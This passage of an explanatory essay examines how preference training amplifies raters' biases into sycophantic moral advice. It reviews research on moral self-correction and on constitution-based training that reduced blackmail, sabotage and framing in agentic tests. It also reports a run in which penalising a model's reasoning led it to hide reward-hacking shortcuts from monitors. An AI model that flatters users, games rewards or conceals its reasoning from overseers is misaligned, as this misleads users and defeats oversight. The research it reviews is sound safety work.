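If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If raters prefer A 55% of the time, A's score has to be higher than B's by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. In the idealised case, the best compromise between the two is

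new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

where β is how hard the training pushes for a high score. The raters' reasons appear nowhere in these formulas. If raters tend to pick replies that are accurate, accuracy earns a higher score, and if they tend to pick replies that are pleasant, so does pleasantness.

### How a slight preference becomes a lean

Suppose the model originally agrees with the manager in half of its replies, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The formula then gives these results:

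| Training pressure (β) | Replies that agree with the manager |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

When the pressure, β, is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and when β is higher, the model exaggerates that split. These values are only illustrative, but at a β of 10, the manager would read the case against silence about one time in eight, although the raters were almost evenly divided.

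The change is largest when the model was undecided before training. If it had agreed in only 1% of its replies, the same pressure would raise that to 7%. Moral dilemmas are therefore more affected than questions the model already answers firmly.

A developer can also leave the model as it is, have it write several drafts, and send the user the highest-scoring one. In this example agreeing replies always score higher than challenges, so with four drafts the manager sees a challenge only if all four are challenges, which happens 6% of the time. The result would be the same whether raters preferred agreement 51% of the time or 99%.

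Raters who dislike obvious flattery don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose that one in ten of the agreeing replies is so fawning that 90% of raters prefer the challenge, while 55% still prefer the other agreeing replies to the challenge. On average, the agreeing replies now score slightly lower than the challenging ones, so very light training would make agreement a little rarer. But at a pressure of 10, the model stops writing the fawning replies, writes more of the tactful ones, and agrees with the manager 87% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that averages can mislead in this way because strong training gives most weight to the highest-scoring replies.

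The researchers also tested whether real reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts then increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. A chatbot company's own reward model may do better or worse than the public ones.

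One remedy is to lower the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such replies. In the table's example, this penalty would be 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. But the remedy requires someone to decide which beliefs are false. This is easy for a wrong date, but if the manager believes that staying silent is right, nobody can label that belief false without first settling the dilemma. Penalizing all agreement instead would produce an adviser that argues with people who are right.

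*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a choice between two replies can't record everything a rater thinks about them, that agreement with the user is one of the surface features it does capture, and that more data won't fix this. More ratings of the same kind would only measure the same preference more precisely, but a developer can also ask raters different questions, such as having them mark separately whether a reply considers the other people involved.

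### Who the raters are

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters prefer agreement. A rater may find the supportive reply kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief. The researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason matters much, flattery should be worst when people rate replies to their own questions, as users do when they click a thumbs-up. Independent raters would weaken the link between the person who asks and the person who judges, but they would still bring opinions of their own.

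Those opinions can decide what a chatbot recommends on a moral question. Suppose that in one community 70% of people prefer the reply that recommends reporting the colleague, and in another, where loyalty counts for more, only 30% do. If a developer recruits five of every eight raters from the first community and the rest from the second, 55% of all choices will favour reporting. If another developer recruits only three of every eight from the first, 45% will. If both start with an undecided model and train at a pressure of 10, the first developer's chatbot will recommend reporting 88% of the time and the second's 12%, even though neither developer set out to take a side.

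Pooling the choices also hides how strongly the raters disagreed. A preference of 55% could mean that every rater was nearly indifferent, or that 55 out of 100 were sure the colleague should be reported and 45 were just as sure that he shouldn't. The reward model learns the same scores either way. Little is lost if the raters were indifferent, but if they were sure, training favors the majority's answer and the scores don't show that almost half the raters firmly rejected it.

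To preserve the dispute, a developer first has to keep the individual ratings and some record of who gave them. Deciding how the model should then answer is harder. It could reproduce the split, recommending reporting in 55% of its replies and silence in 45%. That would represent the raters faithfully, but two managers with the same case would get opposite advice almost half the time, and neither would know that the other view existed.

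Putting the disagreement inside each reply would help more. Raters could reward replies that set out the strongest view on each side in terms its supporters would accept, and that identify what the choice depends on. This fits Snoswell and colleagues' idea that a case can have several reasonable responses. But the manager, who has to act, would get less of a recommendation.

Another possibility is to score replies separately for each group and choose the one whose lowest score is highest. With invented scores out of ten, it might work like this:

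| Reply | First community | Second community | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him today | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Keep quiet | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Give him a day to come forward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reporting him today has the highest average score, but the compromise has the highest minimum score. Choosing by the minimum protects a minority from being outvoted, though only if the developer counted it as a group. It also gives every counted group something close to a veto. When one group holds a cruel view, a reply everybody can tolerate may be worse than one most people prefer.

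### Asking the model to correct itself

Developers might worry less about imperfect ratings if a trained model could correct its own moral errors when told to. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), using models with 810 million to 175 billion weights. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, but a model that relies on stereotypes will pick the grandfather.

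The researchers added a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and had the model first write about how it would do so. This reduced the measured bias by 84% in the largest model. The ability to reduce bias on request appeared in models with at least 22 billion weights and generally grew with size and with preference training.

The result was important for its time, but the phrase "moral self-correction" covers more than the experiments tested. They measured stereotyping and discrimination, the stereotype questions had an answer key, and none of the experiments involved a dilemma like the manager's.

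Correction could also overshoot. In a test about admission to a law school class, the largest model rated Black students' chances 3 percentage points lower than those of otherwise identical white students. With the instruction and the written reasoning, it rated them 7 points higher. The model treated the two groups equally after about 200 steps of preference training, and with further training it favoured Black students. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people would want this as a remedy for past injustice, but the instruction had asked for an answer that ignored race.

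Later work suggested that the ability was shallower than it had seemed. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a model with only 3.8 billion weights could self-correct, which the researchers attribute to careful safety training. They also asked models for biased answers. No model handled this well on every test, and two versions of Llama 2, including the largest model tested, became more biased than with no instruction. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-correction is not moral reasoning. An adviser whose fairness depends on the user asking for it gives the least protection when the user wants something else, as a manager with a grudge might.

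Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning has a similar weakness because models learn to react to surface cues. A model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat so immigrants can go home, although both express hostility to the same people. In the expenses case, such a model might react to "falsified his claims" but miss the problem with "got creative with his receipts".

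Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train models on the steps of a diagnosis. For a reply with no openly offensive words, the training text sets out the actions it implies, their consequences, the moral values at stake, and what would have to change. They fine-tuned three small models this way and report that the method worked best across tests of social bias, toxic language and attempts to bypass safety rules, some of them quite different from the training data. Another language model wrote the explanations, so any mistakes in its moral reasoning could have passed into the training. Recognising disguised hostility is also harder than spotting a slur but still easier than weighing fairness against the needs of a sick child.

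### Teaching reasons from a written document

Raters' choices are a poor way to teach models why an answer is better, because nobody explains them. Developers can instead write their principles in a document and have a model apply them. People's judgement then enters mainly through the document, which a few authors can discuss and revise, instead of through thousands of separate choices. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods because they avoid inheriting the raters' biases. But both the document and the model that interprets it can have biases of their own.

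*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used its constitution to create training data. Claude took one section of the constitution and wrote a scenario in which a user wanted advice on a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It drafted and improved the user's question and wrote an answer, then reread the conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit it. Many of these users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the finished answers advised them in line with the constitution.

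Anthropic wanted to know whether this would change how a model behaves when the dilemma is its own. Its tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in order to reach a goal. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
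| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations made surprisingly little difference, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped a lot. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The final rewrite was essential, since the rate was 19% without it.

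Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

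This is the best evidence that moral training can carry over to very different situations, here from giving advice to acting. It doesn't show that the advice got better, because Kutasov and colleagues measured whether Claude would commit blackmail, and few people find blackmail a hard moral question. The training could even introduce a bias, though nobody has tested for this. If a model reads thousands of answers that steer people away from breaking norms, it may come to favour following rules in general, which would push the manager towards reporting.

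Developers can also train a model on texts *about* its principles. In another of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on texts about different principles. Whoever writes the principles can therefore change what a model learns from all the later examples. This helps a developer who has chosen good principles, but it gives a few authors even more influence than the raters had.

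### How far does training carry over?

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt failed in the way Lindsey describes, and they succeeded only after trying many variants of the data. Their experiments also used models from 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while Lindsey, writing in December 2026, also covers problems in newer models. It seems safest to assume that a moral correction is narrow until tests that look nothing like the training show otherwise.

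Some corrections work beyond the cases they were trained on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted, and the gains extended to a test the agents had not trained on, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

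That is a good reason to doubt *Via Negativa*'s suggestion that flattery is beyond repair. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether each attempt had worked. Developers could use the same approach against invented rules or verdicts that change with the order of the options, because researchers can measure both. They have no benchmark for whether the manager should report the colleague. Training will therefore tend to remove the measurable faults, and a growing share of the remaining ones will be faults that people have to argue about.

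### Penalising what a model writes about its reasons

A developer who finds a bad reason in the text a model writes before answering may want to train it away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

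Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model admitted to fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't admit to rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have mistakenly concluded that shortcuts had become modestly less common, and someone searching for suspicious words would have mistakenly concluded that they had become much less common.

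Google also had a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and did not involve moral advice.

The same thing could easily happen with moral reasons. Suppose a developer finds "the user seems to want permission, so I'll recommend silence" in a model's reasoning and penalises it. The model might stop being swayed by what the user wants, or it might only stop writing the sentence. Either change would avoid the penalty, but in the second case the manager would get the same bad advice and a reviewer would lose the one line that could have exposed it.

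It is safer to read the model's reasoning for evidence without scoring it, and to correct the behaviour instead. The developer could give the model the same case with and without the manager's preference, and penalise it when the verdict changes. This targets the preference's influence directly, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model can become more consistent without making better judgements.

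This protection isn't available for the rationale in the reply, because raters read it when they choose between answers.

Training on reasons worked well for Kutasov and colleagues, who paired good reasons with good behaviour and judged the result by what the model did in unfamiliar situations. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation that the user sees, and they switched off the separate reasoning text in those experiments. But a model trained this way has practised writing admirable explanations, so they are weaker evidence than before of why it reached a verdict. If it tells the manager that fairness to honest colleagues was decisive, a researcher would have to test that by changing the facts that bear on fairness, for instance by making the colleague the only person who files claims, and seeing whether the verdict changes.
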